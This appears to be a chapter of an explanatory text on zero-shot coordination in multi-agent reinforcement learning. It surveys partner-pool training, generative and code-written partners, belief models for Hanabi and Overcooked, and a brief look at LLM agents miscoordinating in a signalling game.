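Other-Play, off-belief learning and the entropy bonus all try to stop arbitrary conventions from forming. Another family of methods lets them form many times over and trains one agent to cope with all of them. This takes two stages:

1. Build a partner pool of K policies, π₁ to π_K, and freeze them.
2. Train a new agent as a best response to the pool, by maximising its average reward with the members:

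J_pool(π) = (1/K) × Σₖ J(π, πₖ)

The agent plays each game with a partner from the pool but does not know which one. Because the partners no longer learn, the agent has to do all the adapting, as it would with a stranger.

An early example is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in 2021 and which uses earlier versions of its self-play agents as less skilled partners. In the same year, Lupu, Cui and colleagues proposed trajectory diversity, which rewards the agents in a training pool for behaving differently from each other as well as for scoring points. Agents trained with such a pool did better than self-play agents with new partners in Hanabi, as Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) recount in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*.

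*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* introduces a later method, CoMeDi, which adds partners one at a time and rewards each for scoring badly with the existing partner it is most compatible with. A new partner could earn this reward by sabotaging the game whenever it recognised that it wasn't playing with a copy of itself. To discourage this, CoMeDi starts some training games with an existing partner in one seat, gives the new partner control of both seats partway through, and counts only the reward after the switch.

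### Two ways to do well with a varied pool

Suppose half the Alices in Bob's pool use one light code and half use the other. There is no wall, and Bob can quit. In a one-round game, his best response is to quit, as before, which scores 0.5 with every Alice, familiar or not. His self-play and cross-play scores are therefore equal, but he has only learned a safe policy.

If each game instead lasts ten rounds and Bob sees the animal after every round, he does best to quit the first round, note which code Alice uses, and name the animal correctly in the other nine. That earns 90.5 points, while always quitting earns 5. In this case, the pool has given him a wider prior over partners, which he uses to work out Alice's code.

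Bob's wider prior still covers only the partners in the training pool. An Alice who reverses her code every round looks like an ordinary partner after round one, so Bob names the wrong animal in round two. Neither of the codes he knows then fits what he has seen.

### Partners from a generative model

A pool of a dozen policies leaves many kinds of partner out. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, try to fill the gaps with a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data. Their method, GAMMA, works as follows:

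1. Pair the members of an existing pool and record 100,000 games.
2. Train an encoder network to compress a player's behaviour in a game into 16 numbers, z, and a decoder network to predict the player's next action from z and the game so far.
3. For each new training game, draw a random z from a bell curve and let the decoder play as the partner.

A value of z between those of two known partners may produce a partner that mixes their habits. The model can also learn from recorded human games. For a "human-adaptive" version, the researchers first trained it on a pool of artificial partners, then adjusted it using a few dozen human games and drew z from around the average value for those games.

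Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent. The games took place in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen.

The new kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, offers tomatoes as well as onions, and a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table compares agents trained directly with each source of partners to agents trained with a generative model of that source.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: generative | Multi-Strategy Counter: direct | Multi-Strategy Counter: generative |
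|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Zhao and colleagues' pool | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

The generative model significantly improved the score in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were Zhao and colleagues' pool in Counter Circuit and human recordings in the new kitchen, where the average fell. The human-adaptive version had the highest averages, 91 and 93, but in the new kitchen its lead over direct training with an imitation of human players could easily be due to chance.

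The model could not generate strategies missing from its data. No CoMeDi partner in the new kitchen used tomatoes, so the model trained on that pool never produced one that did. Liang and colleagues explain that mixing onion and tomato strategies can leave the kitchen in an unrecoverable state, and that CoMeDi's safeguard against sabotage discourages this outcome.

The reason the model helped is less clear. Players complained that the ordinary agents moved onions around for no reason, and the researchers suspect that people had led these agents into situations outside their training. Generated partners would help just by making the training games more varied. This explanation fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that poor state coverage caused most cross-play failures in the original Overcooked.

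### Partners written as code

*PopGen* creates partners from written descriptions. A language model proposes many styles of play, such as a cook who specialises in loading the pot, then picks the best and writes each one as a short program. A second model checks whether the program's play matches the description, and a third suggests corrections. These partners followed their descriptions in 66% of test games on average, compared with 43% for neural partners trained with reward functions written by the language model.

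The researchers trained agents with pools of four such partners, giving more games to difficult ones. For testing, they wrote four other partners by hand for each of four games and kept these from the language models. The *PopGen* agents had the highest average in every game and the highest score with 14 of the 16 partners. In Overcooked they averaged 121, ahead of CoMeDi's 86, but the breakdown is less flattering:

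| Held-out partner in Overcooked | *PopGen* pool | Self-play pool | Fictitious Co-Play | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads the pot | 36 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Loads the pot and starts cooking | 341 | 242 | 150 | 81 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 112 |

One partner accounts for most of the lead. Across the other three, CoMeDi averages 88 and *PopGen* 47. The self-play pools also provided poor training partners. *PopGen* recorded 20 self-play pairs, and for every pair, serving soup rounded to 0% of the completed steps. Agents trained with those pools had therefore rarely or never met a partner that served soup. Self-play agents deliver plenty of soup in other studies, so a better-trained pool might have narrowed the difference.

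Another experiment varied the number of distinct training partners while keeping the amount of training fixed. Every agent trained with one or two partners scored about zero with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, agents' worst scores with held-out partners rose to an average of as much as 39. Overall scores levelled off after four partners.

Four partners would not go far in a game with many conventions. If N conventions are equally likely, n independent training runs will on average find

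N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ]

of them. Finding 90% of 50 conventions would take about 114 runs. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, reduce the cost by putting the whole pool in one network. The partners share most of the network, and each has its own small output section. Training discourages a section from favouring actions that another section has chosen. In a game where two players pick a row and a column from a 50-by-50 table of rewards, every method they tested did badly in cross-play with a pool of two. Their own method improved markedly with a larger pool.

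### Partners with human-like limits

Simmons and colleagues vary what partners can perceive and how fast they can react in a two-player version of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. One player controls the main engine, the other controls the side thrusters, and neither can land alone.

Each partner receives its information 80–110 milliseconds late on average, and its key presses take another 60–80 milliseconds to have an effect. It must also pause between actions, and it cannot detect small changes in speed or tilt. These limits differ between partners, and the delays vary from moment to moment. The researchers trained 45 of these partners to fly the whole craft, then let them control only the side thrusters while a new agent learned to run the main engine.

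They first checked whether the partners resembled people, using ten solo games from each of 20 volunteers. On a combined measure of 22 features of play, the limited partners were 4.1 units from the human players, and ordinary agents were 7.4 units away. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.2 units apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times a second, compared with 1.6 for limited partners and 6.1 for ordinary agents. But people differed much more from each other in how long they held the main engine, and they took about twice as long as either kind of agent to correct a tilt.

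For the cooperation test, the researchers made four kinds of partner and trained ten agents with each kind. All the test partners were new, including those of the same kind as in training:

| Training partners | Score with the same kind | Score with the other three kinds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits | 203 | 267 | +63 |
| A population learning together | 278 | 243 | −35 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280 | 233 | −48 |
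| One partner learning alongside | 243 | 223 | −20 |

The improvement in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because partners with human-like limits were the hardest for every agent to play with. An agent trained with them was bound to find the others easier. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on the same partners, none of which they had trained with, the agents trained with limited partners did about as well as those from Fictitious Co-Play or the population. This result is still useful because it shows that training with slow and inconsistent partners did not harm play with competent ones.

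### The mixture is a prior

Drawing partners uniformly from a pool is itself a choice of prior. Villin and colleagues make this explicit by giving partner k a probability βₖ. Instead of fixing the mixture β in advance, they look for the policy that does best when the mixture is as unfavourable as possible:

max over π of [ min over β of Σₖ βₖ J(π, πₖ) ]

The worst mixture for a given policy puts all its weight on that policy's worst partner, so maximising the average score under the worst mixture is the same as maximising the lowest score with any partner in the pool. The resulting policy guarantees a minimum average score for every mixture of those partners. If the pool and the game are finite, committing to a policy before knowing the mixture does not lower the average score the agent can guarantee.

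A best response to the worst mixture may not have this guarantee. Suppose Bob plays one round and cannot quit. Against an even mixture of the two light codes, every way of guessing earns 0 on average, so "always assume A" is a best response. But it loses 10 with every Alice who uses B. Guessing at random solves the full problem and averages 0 with every Alice, whichever code she uses.

How many points Bob loses through this caution depends on whether he can learn during the game. Suppose Bob can quit for 0.5 in the earlier pool, where nine Alices use A and one uses B. In a one-round game, planning for the worst makes him quit, so he scores 7.5 points less than he would by assuming A. In the ten-round game, he loses the same 7.5 points in the first round only, because after that he knows her code.

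Villin and colleagues tested the idea in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player scores 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. The training pool had nine simple strategies, and the test pool had 512 slight variations on them.

| Training mixture | Average, training pool | Worst, training pool | Average, test pool | Worst, test pool | Largest regret, test pool |
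|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.54 | 2.00 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Worst for score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst for regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |

Of the three agents, the one trained to maximise its worst-case score had the highest minimum score but also the largest regret. As described earlier, it had practised mainly against a constant defector, so preparing for the worst partner had left it, too, with a narrow prior.

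The theory also covers partners outside the pool if they are close enough to a member. If a partner's action probabilities differ from that member's by less than ε in total, the guaranteed score falls by at most εT²R/2, where T is the number of steps and R is the largest reward in one step. Here ε was 0.5, so the bound allows a fall of 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points, far more than the guaranteed score of 3. The test scores are therefore much better evidence than the bound.

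Stronger evidence comes from cooking games with partners from Melting Pot, a benchmark built by another team. Agents trained on the mixture of partners that was worst for their score averaged 274 with the Melting Pot partners, and their lowest score with any partner was 225. Agents trained on a uniform mixture of the same pool averaged 172, and their lowest score was 106. As with the earlier cooking results, faster learning may explain part of the gain.

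### Changing the kitchen

An agent can't rely on a convention such as "use the left-hand pot" if the pots keep moving. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues applied this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), training a single agent in self-play across a large range of computer-generated kitchens. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent cooperated well with people even though it had only played with itself.

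Changing the surroundings removes only conventions that depend on them. If the designers of Cat and Dog moved the lamp and the wall in every game, "on means cat" would still work as well. Zhang and colleagues' self-play agents in the two-goal game had a convention of this sort, which is why they coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied partners and varied positions. Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved.

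In the combined method, both the self-play partners and the new agent train across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without success. Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to the added task of predicting the kitchen's next state, since cross-play scores fell clearly when they removed it. Their agents had never trained in the five standard kitchens, but on average they did better there than agents trained in each of those kitchens separately. The training took a lot of computation, at three billion steps per agent.

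#### Blocking parts of the game

Kang and colleagues get similar variety from a single kitchen by using state blocking, the method that produced the cross-play score of 957 in the four-goal game described earlier. The method picks a situation from recorded games and penalises partners for coming near it. If the blocked situation has a cook standing in a certain corridor, the partners learn to take another route.

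Two policies learn in alternation. The first receives information about which situation is off limits and learns to play well while avoiding it. The second, which is the agent researchers will use, does not receive this information. It plays the ordinary game, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with the first policy.

Some situations are essential, such as picking up a plate, and blocking them would produce useless partners. The method therefore estimates ΔV(s), the value the team loses when situation s is off limits, and chooses s to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV(s)). β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the choice starts uniform and gradually shifts towards situations that can be blocked with little loss.

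The table gives cross-play scores between seeds of the same method:

| Cross-play score | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Generative partners | Varied kitchens | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 74 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 142 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 182 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 129 | 81 | 160 |

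Both kinds of partner were necessary. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without self-play. State blocking also did best with 40 human players in all five standard kitchens. However, Kang and colleagues tuned their own method's settings for each environment and ran the other methods from their official code, which probably widened state blocking's lead.

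Their rerun of Jha and colleagues' method scored below Fictitious Co-Play in three of the four kitchens. This could be consistent with the method's earlier success with people, because an agent trained across generated kitchens may never have practised in the test kitchen, whereas a Fictitious Co-Play agent has. The result suggests that varying the kitchens in training is a poor substitute for varying the partners when the test kitchen is known in advance.

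### Wider beliefs or a safe average?

Training with varied partners sometimes seems to close the gap between self-play and cross-play scores largely by making agents less effective with copies of themselves. In Coordination Ring, Kang and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 159 with copies of themselves and 166 with other seeds, while ordinary self-play pairs scored 287. State blocking avoided this loss in the same kitchen, where its agents scored 333 with copies of themselves and 316 in cross-play.

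Behaviour is better evidence of an agent's beliefs than scores are. The Overcooked agent in *PopGen* changed jobs to suit its partner. With a partner who loaded the pot and started cooking, it added 0.2 onions and served 8.1 soups per game. With one who only fetched dishes and served, it added 5.2 onions and served no soups. Agents trained with self-play pools almost never loaded onions, whoever their partner was. But an agent could switch jobs as the *PopGen* agent did without any expectation about its partner, by fetching a dish whenever the pot is full and an onion whenever it is empty.

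To rule that out, researchers need to compare the agent's choices in the same situation with different partners. Zhang and colleagues did this in the test described earlier and found that the partner's skill affected the agent's choices. In Cramped Room, for example, one agent tended to move away from a poorly trained partner standing to its right. Their agents also predicted people's next movements better than chance, although they had trained only with artificial partners. The predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores, perhaps because skilled players are easier to predict.

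An explicit description of the partner did not reliably help. When Liang and colleagues gave the agent the numbers z that described its partner, it learned faster at first and reached a higher peak in their new kitchen, but its performance fell as training continued. They think the policy overfitted to the encoder's output.

These results support the claim that varied partners can teach an agent to expect different levels of skill and to act on what it sees of them. There is much less evidence that they teach it to expect different private codes. In the four-goal game, state blocking succeeded with partners who followed many different conventions, but agents in that game can see where everyone is heading. In OvercookedV2, where information is hidden, Fictitious Co-Play agents cooperated only weakly.

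### Do the pools resemble the partners an agent will meet?

A more varied pool is not necessarily closer to real partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members of four pools disagreed about what to do in the same situation in the standard kitchens. Their own pool scored 0.30, Fictitious Co-Play 0.31, Zhao and colleagues' method 0.34 and CoMeDi 0.43. The agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' pool did best with people, even though that pool was the least varied. Its partners had also learned in many more kitchens, so the comparison does not show that less disagreement is better, but this kind of variety did not determine which agent did best.

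Cross-play with artificial partners can also rank methods differently from play with people. Fictitious Co-Play beat Zhao and colleagues' method in Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests in the Counter Circuit kitchen. But Zhao and colleagues' method won 76 to 26 when Liang and colleagues tested the two with human players in the same kitchen. Kang's and Liang's teams each trained their own agents, so differences in training may explain some of the reversal.

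Human tests also have limits. About half of Liang and colleagues' players said they were new to Overcooked, and their scores rose as they played more rounds, so an agent's score partly reflects how quickly its partners learned. *PopGen* has no human test. Its hand-written test partners each have a fixed role, and they resemble its training partners more than they resemble a person who changes jobs mid-game. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with all four of their agent types, and to check whether the resulting ranking matches the one from cross-play.

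## Can a belief model read partners it has never met?

An agent trained as a best response to a varied pool of partners must learn from reward alone that they differ and how to tell them apart. Alternatively, this inference can be trained as a separate task, in which a network learns to predict the partner's behaviour, or the hidden facts behind it, and the agent bases its choices on those predictions. Muglich and colleagues applied this approach to Hanabi in 2022. They let self-play agents keep their private conventions and tested whether a network trained on several agents' games could decode the conventions of a new agent.

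### Guessing cards from a stranger's hints

The belief model is a transformer, a network that processes a whole sequence and learns which parts of it matter for each prediction. It takes in everything one player has seen and done so far and predicts the cards in that player's own hand one at a time, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. The simulator records the true cards, so the model needs no reward to learn from games.

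The researchers used two pools of policies. One held the 13 self-play policies described earlier, which average 23.97 with their own partners and 6.26 with each other. The other held 12 Other-Play policies, which average 23.1 and 16.88. For each pool, they trained belief models on games by one, six or twelve policies and tested them on games by policies left out of training. (The Other-Play pool had only twelve policies, so it is unclear which unseen policy could have tested its twelve-policy models.)

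They measured accuracy by cross-entropy:

CE = −(1/H) × Σₕ ln p(true identity of card h)

Here H is the number of cards in the hand. A model that is certain of every card, and right, scores 0. One that gives each true card a probability of 1/5 scores ln 5 ≈ 1.61, so we can read e^CE as the number of equally likely cards the model has narrowed each card down to. Spreading probability evenly over Hanabi's 25 different cards scores 3.22. Giving the true card only 1% scores 4.61, which is worse than the even spread, so a model that confidently misreads a convention can do worse than one that ignores conventions.

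The researchers compared their models with the grounded belief, which uses only the rules and the literal content of hints. They also trained a model on the test policy itself, to show how much that policy's choices reveal. On unseen policies, the models trained with six or twelve policies were nearly as accurate as the model trained on the test policy. Conventions from different seeds evidently have enough in common that a network trained on some can decode others.

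In a further test, the belief model had to predict only whether each card was playable, safe to discard or neither. With the self-play pool, accuracy on this task was more clearly related to how well the test policy played with its most compatible training policy. Muglich and colleagues infer that self-play conventions mostly convey what to do with a card, while Other-Play conventions convey more about which card it is. They suspect that a belief model generalises well if it was trained on either many policies or one very compatible with the test policy. A designer who does not know the future partner can only make sure that the model trains on many policies.

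### Why prediction can teach what reward does not

The example of Bob and his ten Alices, nine of whom use light code A and one code B, shows what a prediction task adds. Let y again be the probability that Bob reads the light correctly after seeing evidence for B. When he learned from reward, the pressure on the network's score for this reading was 2 × y(1 − y). If a network instead learns to predict the animal, using a cross-entropy loss, the pressure is 0.1 × (1 − y), because the B partner supplies a tenth of the examples.

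| Current value of y | Pressure from reward | Pressure from prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.099 |

The two columns use different units, so only the trend within each one matters. Bob learns least from reward when he is most confidently wrong, because he has to try the other reading to find out that it earns reward, and he now tries it only once in a hundred rounds. A predictor is given the right answer every time. It also gets more feedback, because a two-player Hanabi game yields at most 25 points, while every turn comes with the true identities of up to five cards.

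In some games, reward alone can be enough for agents to learn to track their partners. Recurrent Overcooked agents trained by Mon-Williams and colleagues learned to track their partners' speeds without a prediction task, and they also did well with new partners. However, the new partners were not very different from those in training, waiting 0 to 10 time steps between actions instead of 1 to 9.

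### From better guesses to better scores

Muglich and colleagues used the belief model in two ways:

- **Search.** Before each move, the program draws possible hands from the belief model. It then plays out 200 imagined continuations for every legal move, with partners picked at random from the training pool, and chooses the move with the best average.
- **Input to a best response.** The researchers train a best response to six policies and give it the belief model's internal activations as an extra input.

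They tested both with the remaining seven self-play policies and six Other-Play policies:

| Agent | Score with unseen self-play partners | Score with unseen Other-Play partners |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to six policies | 10.29 | 17.49 |
| The same, plus search with a one-policy belief model | 11.32 | 17.81 |
| The same, plus search with a six-policy belief model | 12.01 | 18.31 |
| Best response with belief input | 12.36 | 18.30 |
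| Belief input and six-policy search | 12.47 | 18.41 |

The rise from 10.29 to 12.36 was highly significant in a permutation test (p < 0.0001). The rise from 17.49 to 18.30 just missed the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.06). Adding search to an agent that already had the belief input made no significant difference. Each average has a standard error of about one point, which is too large to explain such a low p-value for a 2-point rise, so the test presumably compared scores game by game or partner by partner.

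All these agents still score far below self-play. In the self-play pool, policies average 17.7 points less in cross-play than in self-play. A plain best response recovered about 23% of that loss, and the belief input recovered another 12%. In the Other-Play pool, where the loss was much smaller, the best response recovered 10% and the belief input another 13%.

The researchers also used belief models from the self-play pool to help agents play with Other-Play partners. The agents scored 18.11 with the belief input and 18.99 with search as well, about the same as with belief models from the Other-Play pool. The researchers take this as evidence that the method works across populations. But the best response without a belief model scored the same 17.49 as before, so it had apparently still trained with Other-Play policies, and only the belief model was new to these partners. Beliefs learned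 from the wrong population also helped about as much as beliefs from the right one, which is a little suspicious. Some of the gain may come from keeping better track of the literal information in a hint, which is the same whoever gives it.

Such accurate beliefs added only about two points, and one likely reason is that they help a player read hints but not give them. The partner still interprets the agent's hints by its own convention, and the search simulates replies from random members of the pool, not from the partner whose hints the agent has been decoding. Another possible reason is covariate shift, which Cui and colleagues warn can affect any neural policy that meets unfamiliar partners. If the belief model learned from games in which each policy played with itself, games with the best response in one seat would differ from its training data.

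### A specialist for each kind of partner

A single best response may also settle into a static, generalist policy that makes little use of what its partner reveals. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* attributes this to the difficulty of learning to adapt, since a network must learn several strategies and remember enough to choose between them. A compromise strategy is easier to find, and small changes to it may bring no improvement. A larger and more varied pool of training partners makes adaptation even harder to learn.

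The paper illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob gains 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, and either player can bail out for 0. Bob then sees the number.

If every number has its own letter, there are 4! = 24 possible codes. Suppose they are equally likely. If Bob always guesses by one fixed code, he is right a quarter of the time on average and his expected score for the game is −8. If he always bails out, he scores 0. He could instead bail out only when he sees a new letter, and remember what it turned out to mean. After three letters he can deduce the fourth, so he bails out of three rounds and scores 13. One network with a memory could therefore do very well in this game.

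In the experiment, however, the single best response increasingly failed to adapt as the pool grew. The proposed alternative, *theory-of-mind-based best-response selection* (TBS), did about as well with a small pool and better with a large one. It works as follows:

1. Test the training partners in cross-play and group those that play well together. Two pairs that score 200 on their own and 150 when mixed have a similarity of 0.75.
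2. Train a separate best response, or specialist, for each group.
3. For each group, train a recurrent network to predict a partner's next high-level action, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. Train one more network on all the groups together.
4. During play, compare each group's predictions with those of the general network, and hand control to the specialist whose group is closest.

The general network's predictions depend on what the partner has done so far, so they should come to resemble the predictions for the partner's group. At the start of an episode there is nothing to compare, so the agent picks a specialist at random.

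The researchers then trained with ten partners in each of seven Overcooked kitchens and tested with ten others. TBS equalled or beat the single best response in six kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. Removing either the grouping or the selection lowered TBS's average score. In Counter Circuit, the researchers also varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners. Both methods improved with more partners here, but TBS improved more than the single best response.

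The comparison probably favours TBS somewhat. Best-response training took 40 million steps, and if each specialist had that budget, the three together trained for three times as many steps as the generalist. The same procedure also produced both the training and test partners, giving each agent random extra rewards for events such as picking up plates.

### Following a partner who changes

TBS worked best when it used evidence from the whole episode, as expected with partners who never change strategy. Updating over fixed types works poorly with people, who do change strategy. Mirsky and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to let beliefs drift back towards the prior.

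Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, use a version of this remedy. Like Liang and colleagues, they compress recorded play into a few numbers and generate training partners from them. They then sort these numbers into K clusters and train one agent that is told which cluster its partner comes from. In a real game nobody can tell it, so after each step it updates a weight w for every cluster c:

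w̃_c ∝ w_c × p_c(partner's action)^η

new w_c = (1 − α) × w̃_c + α/K

Here p_c is the probability, under cluster c, of the action the partner took. With η = 1 and α = 0, this is Bayes' rule over K types. A positive α gives every cluster a minimum weight, so none needs a long run of evidence to recover. The agent acts on the cluster with the highest weight.

One test replaced the partner halfway through a game of 2,400 steps. A version without the α term could not update its belief to the new partner and earned less reward in the second half. Without α, the belief multiplies all the evidence together, so if the first 1,200 steps favour one cluster and later steps favour another equally strongly, the odds return to even only as the game ends. The full method avoids this by quickly discounting old evidence. With the α = 0.4 it used, evidence from five steps ago keeps only about 8% (0.6⁵) of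 its influence. The agent therefore relies mostly on its partner's last few actions, which helps when the partner changes jobs but discards useful evidence when the partner keeps the same one.

The test kitchens were harder than the standard ones, with two recipes and time limits on orders. The table shows scores with 12 unseen partners, each with its own job preferences. All three agents had trained with other partners of this kind.

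| Kitchen | With inferred clusters | Generated partners only | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

Inferring the partner's cluster helped greatly in two kitchens, but it performed about the same as a plain best response in Ring and worse in Forced Coordination. Li and colleagues attribute the worse result to generated partners that were too unskilled to provide much reward. Their training also gave more games to difficult partners, which added to the problem.

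The benefit of inference also depended on how well the partners were divided into clusters. In Open, an agent trained with a single cluster, which leaves nothing to infer, scored 651. An agent trained with eleven clusters, the number an automatic criterion recommended, scored 866, but agents trained with four and sixteen clusters scored only 620 and 649.

In a study with 119 people, the agent scored significantly higher than both alternatives, although it had never trained on human data. Participants also rated it higher than the plain best response for fluency and trust.

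### When the partner is out of sight

Yang and colleagues used similar kitchens to train a module that forms beliefs about hidden partners, but each cook could see only a 7-by-7 area around itself. One part of the module predicts which small region the partner is in now and where it will be up to 20 steps later. Another predicts the partner's next few actions and its longer-term habits. The module has its own memory, and the researchers prevent reward from changing it, so it learns only to predict. The policy receives these predictions and learns from reward how to use them.

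With 12 unseen partners in the Open kitchen, their agent averaged 249, compared with 163 for Liang and colleagues' method. Some of the gain came from an improved way of generating partners. The agent scored 182 with that change alone and 183 with the belief module alone. It also had the highest average in the other three kitchens, though its lead in Forced Coordination was well within the margin of error. In a study with 66 people, it earned the most reward and most often ranked first for ease of cooperation.

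Yang and colleagues also tested whether the agent acts on its belief about the partner, which linear probes cannot show because they only detect stored information. They set the module's message to zero and left the observations and the policy's own memory unchanged. The agent's choices changed little while the partner was in view, more once it had left, and less again after a long absence, when the belief had become vague. Rewards fell most with the partners who spent the most time out of sight. These results are good evidence that the agent does act on its belief.

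When the researchers trained and tested the agents with a full view of the kitchen, their own agent scored 256 and Liang and colleagues' method scored 143. Finding a hidden partner therefore cannot explain the whole advantage. Predicting what a visible partner will do next may explain some of the rest.

Adding a prediction task does not always help, either. When the researchers trained the ordinary policy network in Liang and colleagues' agent to predict the partner's location and action as well, its score fell from 163 to 89. Enlarging the network without adding the task did not help, as that version scored 146. Keeping the belief in a separate memory may explain the difference, but the two versions also predicted somewhat different things, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

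### When does inference beat caution?

Suppose a game lasts T rounds. A cautious policy earns c per round with anyone, the right specialist earns v and the wrong one earns w. If the agent starts with the wrong specialist and needs n rounds to find the right one, inference pays when

n < T × (v − c) / (v − w)

In the signalling game, bailing out earns 0, the right code earns 1 and a randomly chosen code loses 0.5 on average, so inference is worthwhile if it takes no more than 10 of the 16 rounds. In a 16-round Cat and Dog, removing the wall earns 5, the right light code earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10, which lowers the limit to just under 4 rounds.

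In a very long game, where the reward lost while searching is negligible, choosing a specialist beats caution only if the chance of settling on the wrong one is below the same fraction, (v − c) / (v − w). This limit is two thirds in the signalling game and one quarter in Cat and Dog. A better safe option lowers the limit, so the inference has to be more reliable.

An agent can avoid much of the early loss by playing safe until it has some evidence, as Bob does when he bails out on each new letter. TBS instead begins with a random specialist. A method can also adapt too slowly for its game. Li and colleagues tested PACE, which rewards an agent for actions that help it identify its partner. PACE averaged 313, compared with 344 for a plain best response and 606 for their own agent. They think it could not form a belief quickly enough because it was designed to adapt over several games.

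#### A partner outside every cluster

Methods that choose from a list have a problem when the partner is not on it. In the signalling game, two different codes agree on at most two of the four letters, so a specialist in the wrong code can do no better than break even if it never bails out. A pool of ten independently learned codes has a 35% chance of including Alice's, and a pool of fifty has an 88% chance. This may be why selection benefits so much from a larger pool. A Bob who learns the meaning of each letter as he goes needs no list and scores 13 with any of the codes. Muglich and colleagues' belief model is closer to this Bob, since it predicts cards directly without first assigning the partner to a group.

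Li and colleagues argue that when a partner uses a truly new strategy, their agent does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training. The theorem they rely on limits how much worse the agent predicts its partner's actions than the best sequence of clusters would, but not how much reward it loses. A cluster can predict most of a partner's movements and still lead the agent to respond wrongly at a critical moment. They acknowledge that the agent can only generalise to partners who behave like those in its training data.

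Some of their results suggest how much an unfamiliar kind of partner lowers the score. Besides the agent in the table, they trained one version with a partner pool from Fictitious Co-Play and another with a pool from Zhao and colleagues' method. With the same test partners, these scored 710 and 721 in Open, compared with 842 for the agent whose training partners resembled the test partners. In Ring, they scored 596 and 568, compared with 648. The inference was therefore somewhat specialised to its training pool, but in these kitchens it still beat the corresponding best responses by a wide margin. These partners differed mainly in which jobs they preferred, which an agent can see. A partner with an unfamiliar private code would be a harder test.

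An inference model can also be wrong without the agent detecting it. TBS compares its networks' predictions with each other but never checks them against what the partner does next. If the general network misjudges an unusual partner, the agent will choose the wrong specialist. Li and colleagues' method does check its predictions, but it always acts on the leading cluster, even if every cluster predicts badly. An agent could use the statistical test that Albrecht and colleagues developed to detect poor predictions and switch to a cautious policy, but neither method includes such a fallback.

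## Do agents built on large language models avoid the problem?

A belief model trained on recorded games can decode only conventions that resemble those in its data. Developers pretrain a large language model to predict text that covers far more conventions, including rule books, strategy guides and research papers on cooperation. This gives it expectations about partners before it meets any, and it can play an unfamiliar game from a written description while its weights stay fixed. Two language-model agents therefore never learn a game together, so they lack the feedback that turned Alice's chance habit into a code. But each can still choose a code on its own and wrongly expect the other to have chosen the same one.

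Hayler and colleagues distinguish two ways of building agents on large language models. A *text agent* reads the rules, its role and the game so far, and replies with one action, so every move needs a new call to the model. A *code agent* reads only the rules and writes a joint policy, which is a program that plays every seat. Two programs written by the same model correspond to two training runs with different random seeds. A text agent writes no joint policy, so self-play for text agents means giving both roles to the same model.

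### Opposite codes that both seem natural

Hayler and colleagues tested both kinds of agent on nine small games, each meant to isolate one difficulty. The games include Cat and Dog, a tunnel with a stretch too narrow for two players to pass each other, a bridge that collapses if both stay on it, and several games of matching levers or signals. The code agents used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. In the prompts, the researchers explained cross-play and asked for a high cross-play score.

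In one game of Cat and Dog between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code for the light and that removing the wall was very safe. It signalled anyway, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, so it naturally means a dog. The pair lost 10 points. Neither had trained with a partner who used its code, yet each acted as if its own reading were nearly certain.

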